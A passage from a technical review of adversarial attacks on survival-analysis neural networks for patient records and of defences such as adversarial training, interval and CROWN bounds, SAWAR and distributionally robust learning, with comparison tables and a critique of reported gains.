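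*SurvAttack* treats the survival model as a black box, but its group attack uses each patient's true survival time and whether it was censored. An attacker in a hospital would not yet know these outcomes. The paper suggests that the attacker could judge urgency from a doctor's early assessment or an accurate earlier prediction, but neither would reveal the exact order in which patients fall ill.

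The attacker also needs other patients' data to calculate which codes occur together and to train the network that measures similarity. The paper calls transfer attacks unrealistic partly because they require training data, but its own method has a similar requirement. The near-zero C-indices are therefore better treated as stress-test results than as a forecast of what an outsider could do.

An attacker can target a single patient using only the model's prediction after each edit, but the attack would barely change the C-index. In a group of 100 patients who all had the event, each patient is in 99 of the 4,950 pairs, so altering one record can change the C-index by at most 0.02.

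### Who could alter a record, and has anyone done so?

Patients can give false answers about smoking, symptoms or past illnesses. Doctors and nurses enter diagnoses, prescriptions and some measurements, and billing staff assign many of the codes. An intruder with access to the database could change almost anything, including laboratory results that the others can't easily alter. Most of these people couldn't run FGSM or PGD, but anyone who can edit a record and see the new prediction can use trial and error to look for edits that change it.

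In *SurvAttack*, the last of five visits received 63% of the added codes and more than half of the removals and replacements. Someone who could edit only the current visit might therefore still achieve much of the attack's effect. However, hospitals often assign billing codes after the patient has gone home, which is too late to affect a model that makes its predictions during the stay.

There are plausible motives too. *SurvAttack* gives the example of a less urgent patient taking a critical patient's place in intensive care. A hospital might also add diagnoses to increase its payments, and American authorities have already brought many fraud cases over diagnosis codes that the medical records did not support. Such changes could distort a survival model's predictions even if nobody meant to attack it.

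The studies discussed here tested attacks only on stored data, and none reports a real attack on a clinical survival network. This is only weak evidence that no real attack has happened, because a few false codes would look like ordinary mistakes.

People have, however, falsified records to change a simpler survival score. In 2012 and 2013, auditors in Germany found that several transplant centres had reported false data about patients waiting for a liver, including dialysis that never took place. The waiting list used the MELD score, which estimates the risk of death within three months and originated in a Cox model. The scoring rules set creatinine to 4 mg/dl for patients who recently had dialysis. If a patient's true value is 1 mg/dl, a false report of dialysis adds about 13 points on a scale from 6 to 40.

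## Can training make survival models more robust, and at what cost?

The usual defence against FGSM and PGD is to train the network on altered records. Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest loss on the recorded data. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that give the lowest loss after an attacker has done as much damage as the budget allows:

min_θ max_x′ J(θ, x′), with every variable in x′ within ε of its value in x

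The inner maximum is the worst case that an attack searches for. Computing it exactly at every training step would take too long, so practical methods approximate it. Potter and colleagues compared four approximations for survival networks.

The training method that needs the least computation adds Gaussian noise to each record. Potter and colleagues use noise with variance ε and clip it at ±ε. At ε = 0.1 the standard deviation is 0.32, so about three-quarters of the values are clipped, and most variables move up or down by 0.1 at random. As a result, the network rarely trains on anything close to the worst case.

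Training with FGSM or PGD replaces the inner maximum with the loss the attack reaches. That loss can't exceed the true maximum, so the network may learn to resist this attack while a stronger one still succeeds. FGSM adds one gradient computation per training step, and PGD adds one for each attack step.

CROWN-IBP computes an upper bound on the loss across all perturbations within the budget, and training then lowers that bound.

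### Interval bounds on a small network

Take an invented network with two standardised inputs, age x₁ and creatinine x₂. Its two ReLU units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.1)

G = h₁ − h₂

For a patient with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, h₁ is 0.5, h₂ is 0.1 and the log-risk score G is 0.4. At ε = 0.1, interval bound propagation (IBP) works as follows:

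1. The input to each unit can move by at most ε times the sum of the unit's absolute weights, which is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. The first unit's input is therefore between 0.2 and 0.8, and the second's is between −0.2 and 0.4.
2. The ReLU leaves the first range as it is and cuts the second to 0 to 0.4.
3. G is at most 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 and at least 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2.

The true range of G is only 0.2 to 0.6. IBP overestimates it by treating the two units as independent. For h₁ to reach 0.8, age has to be 1.1 and creatinine 0.4, but then h₂ is 0.4, not 0.

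CROWN avoids much of this error by replacing each ReLU with straight lines and keeping track of the inputs. The output of a ReLU is never below its input, so h₂ is at least x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.1. The input to h₁ is always positive here, which gives

G ≤ (2x₁ − x₂ − 1) − (x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.1) = x₁ + x₂ − 1.1

This is at most 0.6 within the budget. A similar line for the lower limit gives 0.13. FGSM on G raises both variables by 0.1 and also reaches 0.6, so 0.6 is the highest value G can take within the budget. The patient's hazard can therefore increase by at most 22%, whereas IBP alone gives an upper bound of 49%.

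CROWN-IBP uses the fast interval rule for the hidden layers and CROWN's lines for the final bound. In deeper networks, the bound usually gets looser with each layer. Potter and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 50 units each.

The bound is a formula in the network's weights, so gradient descent can lower it like any other loss. The auto_LiRPA software library extends the bound from G to the whole loss. For a patient who had the event, the bound covers both higher and lower predicted risk, so it always includes the more damaging direction, which FGSM sometimes misses.

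### SAWAR's loss

SAWAR adds the CROWN-IBP bound to the ordinary loss:

SAWAR loss = κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (upper bound on the worst-case loss)

Both parts contain the full negative log-likelihood and the ranking loss. Potter and colleagues set κ to 0.5, which weights the two parts equally. Setting κ to 1 gives ordinary training. At κ = 0, they found that different patients' survival curves moved closer together, because the easiest way for a model to withstand changes in its inputs is to rely less on them.

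Training starts without perturbation, for a number of epochs (passes through the training data) that depends on the dataset. The perturbation budget then rises steadily from 0 to 0.5 over 30 epochs, and training may not stop until the budget reaches 0.5. A gradual rise makes sense because a large budget at the start could push the network towards ignoring its inputs before it has learned anything from them.

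A final budget of 0.5 is generous, since in METABRIC it would allow a change of about six years in a patient's age. Two patients who differ by less than one standard deviation on every variable could also end up with the same record after perturbation. The network can give that record only one score, which pulls the two patients' predictions together even if one died early and the other lived for years. In Aids2, where age is the only continuous variable, this applies to any two patients in the same categories whose ages are less than one standard deviation apart.

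The method also limits the choice of survival model. Potter and colleagues want to extend SAWAR from the exponential model to the Weibull model, in which the hazard can rise or fall over time, but auto_LiRPA would first have to support raising time to a learned power.

### Which defence holds up best under FGSM?

The table compares the methods under FGSM on Potter and colleagues' ten datasets. It gives each method's average rank by C-index, from 1 (best) to 6 (worst), and its average C-index.

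| Method | Rank, unaltered | C-index | Rank, ε = 0.1 | C-index | Rank, ε = 1 | C-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAFT (no defence) | 3.3 | 0.69 | 5.2 | 0.50 | 3.8 | 0.19 |
| Gaussian noise | 4.3 | 0.68 | 5.2 | 0.50 | 4.4 | 0.19 |
| FGSM training | 4.5 | 0.68 | 4.0 | 0.55 | 3.1 | 0.24 |
| PGD training | 4.1 | 0.68 | 3.2 | 0.56 | 2.7 | 0.25 |
| AAE-Cox | 2.5 | 0.69 | 1.9 | 0.61 | 3.8 | 0.19 |
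| SAWAR | 2.3 | 0.70 | 1.5 | 0.62 | 3.2 | 0.25 |

At ε = 0.1, the attack reduces DRAFT to random guessing, while SAWAR keeps somewhat more than half of its margin above chance. Training with noise gives no protection. At ε = 1, PGD training has a better average rank than SAWAR, but the difference hardly matters because both have an average C-index of 0.25 and order most pairs of patients incorrectly.

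AAE-Cox comes second at ε = 0.1 although it isn't trained on altered records. Its adversarial autoencoder (AAE) learns to compress patients' data, and is called adversarial because it also learns to keep a second network from distinguishing the compressed records from random draws. A Cox-type network then predicts risk from the compressed record. The compression may remove some of the small changes that FGSM makes, or FGSM may be a weak attack on this design. Potter and colleagues don't count AAE-Cox as truly robust, and they suggest that its additional parameters give an attacker more to exploit.

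Results vary widely between datasets, which the averages do not show. The next table gives the C-index on three datasets before and after an FGSM attack at ε = 0.1.

| Method | Framingham | attacked | Aids2 | attacked | prostate | attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAFT | 0.722 | 0.468 | 0.570 | 0.376 | 0.668 | 0.435 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.719 | 0.473 | 0.569 | 0.386 | 0.562 | 0.394 |
| FGSM training | 0.715 | 0.570 | 0.566 | 0.508 | 0.571 | 0.407 |
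| PGD training | 0.717 | 0.603 | 0.567 | 0.515 | 0.588 | 0.431 |
| AAE-Cox | 0.733 | 0.636 | 0.573 | 0.474 | 0.690 | 0.597 |
| SAWAR | 0.737 | 0.665 | 0.569 | 0.493 | 0.657 | 0.579 |

On Framingham, SAWAR loses 0.07 and DRAFT, which has no defence, loses 0.25. On Aids2, FGSM and PGD training both beat SAWAR, though no method does much better than chance. On the prostate cancer data, networks trained with FGSM or PGD do no better under attack than DRAFT.

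### The cost on unaltered records

FGSM and PGD training rank below DRAFT on unaltered records. Their average C-index is about 0.01 lower, but nearly all of this difference comes from the prostate data, where the C-index is 0.10 lower with FGSM training and 0.08 lower with PGD training. On the other nine datasets, it is only about 0.002 lower on average.

The attacks may not have caused the drop in performance on the prostate data. The drop is even larger (0.11) after training with random noise, which is much milder. The noise-trained network's negative log-likelihood on unaltered prostate records is 901, against 337 for DRAFT, which looks like overfitting. DRAFT could stop training as soon as its results on the validation data got worse. The other networks presumably had to keep training until the budget reached 0.5, and with only about 300 patients in the training set, the extra epochs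 could have caused the overfitting.

FGSM and PGD training seem to worsen the IBS more consistently. On unaltered records, both have an average IBS rank of 4.7, compared with 2.7 for DRAFT.

On unaltered records, SAWAR's C-index is higher than DRAFT's on seven of the ten datasets and 0.01 higher on average. However, more than 90% of the total gain comes from LeukSurv and stagec, and stagec's test set is tiny. The two methods perform almost equally on the other eight datasets, with SAWAR lower by 0.02 on retinopathy and 0.01 on prostate. The results support the claim that SAWAR does little harm to ordinary predictions, but they are weak evidence that it improves them.

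### The gain of "up to 150%"

The abstract says that SAWAR improves generalisation "by up to 150% compared to baselines". None of the published averages is exactly 150%, but the figure most resembles SAWAR's relative gain in C-index over DRAFT under FGSM. Averaged over the datasets, that gain is 1.6% on unaltered records, 27% at ε = 0.1, 178% at ε = 0.3 and 40% at ε = 1.

As in the certified test, datasets on which DRAFT's C-index is close to zero inflate the average percentage gain. On zinc at ε = 0.3, DRAFT scores 0.068 and SAWAR 0.446, a gain of 556%, but both are worse than guessing, which would score about 0.5. Across all ten datasets at this ε, the average gain is 178%, but the mean C-index is 0.23 for DRAFT and 0.49 for SAWAR, so a doctor couldn't use either model's ranking.

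### Does the certified test favour SAWAR?

SAWAR has an advantage in Potter and colleagues' certified test because its training lowers the same kind of bound. The negative log-likelihood results on Framingham at ε = 0.5 show how much this can matter.

| Method | FGSM attack | Certified test |
|---|---|---|
| DRAFT | 2,970 | 13,300 |
| PGD training | 1,790 | 85,900 |
| SAWAR | 1,680 | 1,510 |

Under FGSM, PGD training is nearly as good as SAWAR and much better than no defence, but in the certified test it looks more than six times worse than no defence. PGD training probably made the network harder to attack but left it with weights that produce loose bounds. SAWAR's tighter bound is still useful to a hospital that wants a guarantee, because a loose bound guarantees little even if the network is robust. But SAWAR's large lead in the certified test doesn't mean it withstands real attacks that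 much better than the other methods.

SAWAR's loss is even lower in the certified test than under FGSM because the test only raises hazards, which can improve predictions for patients who died early.

The FGSM results are fairer evidence, and SAWAR also leads on them at ε = 0.1, with average ranks of 1.3 by IBS and 1.4 by negative log-likelihood. However, FGSM is the only actual attack in the comparison, and image networks trained with FGSM have often resisted it but failed against PGD. Testing the defended survival networks with PGD, including separate runs that raise and lower G, would show whether they have the same weakness.

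### Robustness from ignoring the patient

A model that gives every patient the same hazard has a C-index of 0.5 at every budget. It would therefore match DRAFT under FGSM at ε = 0.1 and slightly beat SAWAR at ε = 0.3. Comparisons of defences should include such a model as a baseline.

Potter and colleagues discuss this danger and argue that SAWAR's predictions still differ between patients about as much as DRAFT's. They plotted the range containing the middle 90% of individual survival curves. Stronger adversarial training narrowed this range slightly, but SAWAR's range did not differ drastically from DRAFT's.

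A wide range of survival curves shows that the network responds to its inputs, but not that it responds correctly. The C-index on unaltered records is better evidence, because a model that ignored its inputs could not reach SAWAR's average of 0.70. Potter and colleagues also cite the close match between SAWAR's average survival curve and the Kaplan–Meier curve, the standard estimate of survival in a whole group, as a sign of good calibration. However, a model that gave every patient the Kaplan–Meier curve would match it perfectly, so the match does not show that SAWAR distinguishes between patients.

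Training may also shrink the differences between patients' scores, which is a milder version of the problem. Halving every G halves the gaps between patients, but it also halves how far an attack can move each score, so the same pairs swap places and the C-index under attack stays the same. The negative log-likelihood under attack improves, however, because the hazards no longer reach such extreme values. This may have happened on Aids2. Under FGSM at ε = 1, SAWAR has the lowest negative log-likelihood of the six methods (584, against 616 for FGSM training), but its C-index is only 0.26, against 0.36 for FGSM training. Shrinking alone can't explain SAWAR's lead in C-index on most other datasets.

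### Protection against a different population

Penalising large coefficients is a simpler way to make a model less steep. *Distributionally Robust Learning in Survival Analysis* (Jin, Wise and Paschalidis, 2025) derives such a penalty for the linear Cox model by preparing it for the worst case among patient populations that differ somewhat from the training data. The method measures this difference by the Wasserstein distance. For two groups of equal size, this is the smallest average distance one would have to move the patients in one group to make it match the other.

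The adversary may choose any population within a distance ε of the training data. With 1,000 patients and ε = 0.1, it could move every patient by 0.1 or move one patient by 100 and leave the rest alone. Unlike an evasion attack, it may also change the recorded times. Jin and colleagues prove that the worst case is never higher than

ε · ‖(β, α)‖ + (average adjusted loss)

where β contains the model's coefficients and α is the price of changing a recorded time. The two are equal if the patients' variables can take any real value. For ages and yes-or-no diagnoses, which can't, the formula may overstate the danger.

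If the distance between two records is the largest difference in any one variable, the penalty is ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients, plus ε times the absolute value of α. The first term equals the most that an attacker with budget ε can change G in a linear Cox model, so minimising this worst case also limits how much FGSM or PGD can change it.

If no patient's data changes by more than ε, the average change can't exceed ε either, so the adversary's options include every evasion attack with that budget on the training patients. But the guarantee concerns the average loss, so one patient's prediction could still change a lot. The loss also differs from the usual partial likelihood because it holds the other patients' data fixed while one record changes. A censored patient has no loss of their own, and the adversary therefore gains nothing by altering that patient's record.

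Other distributionally robust methods leave patients' data unchanged. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models Under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, by Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), describes one that changes only how much each patient counts in training. It aims to make the model also work for groups that are rare in the training data, such as older patients or those from a particular hospital, even when those groups are unlabelled.

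When the loss is a simple sum over patients, the method first discards the patients with the highest losses as possible recording errors, then concentrates on those with the highest losses among the rest. With 100 patients, it might discard 5 and concentrate on 19 of the remaining 95. The Cox partial likelihood isn't such a sum, because each patient also appears in other patients' risk sets. Kim and colleagues therefore alternate between making small updates to the patients' weights and updating the network's parameters.

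This kind of training could help a hospital whose patients are older than those in the training data. It does not directly protect against a mistyped creatinine value, because it tests the network only at the records of real patients, and G could be as steep as before between those records.

Trimming, the first step, works against adversarial training because it removes high-loss records, which FGSM and PGD create for the network to learn from. A method that combined the two would have to trim the data before running the attack, or it would discard many of the altered records.
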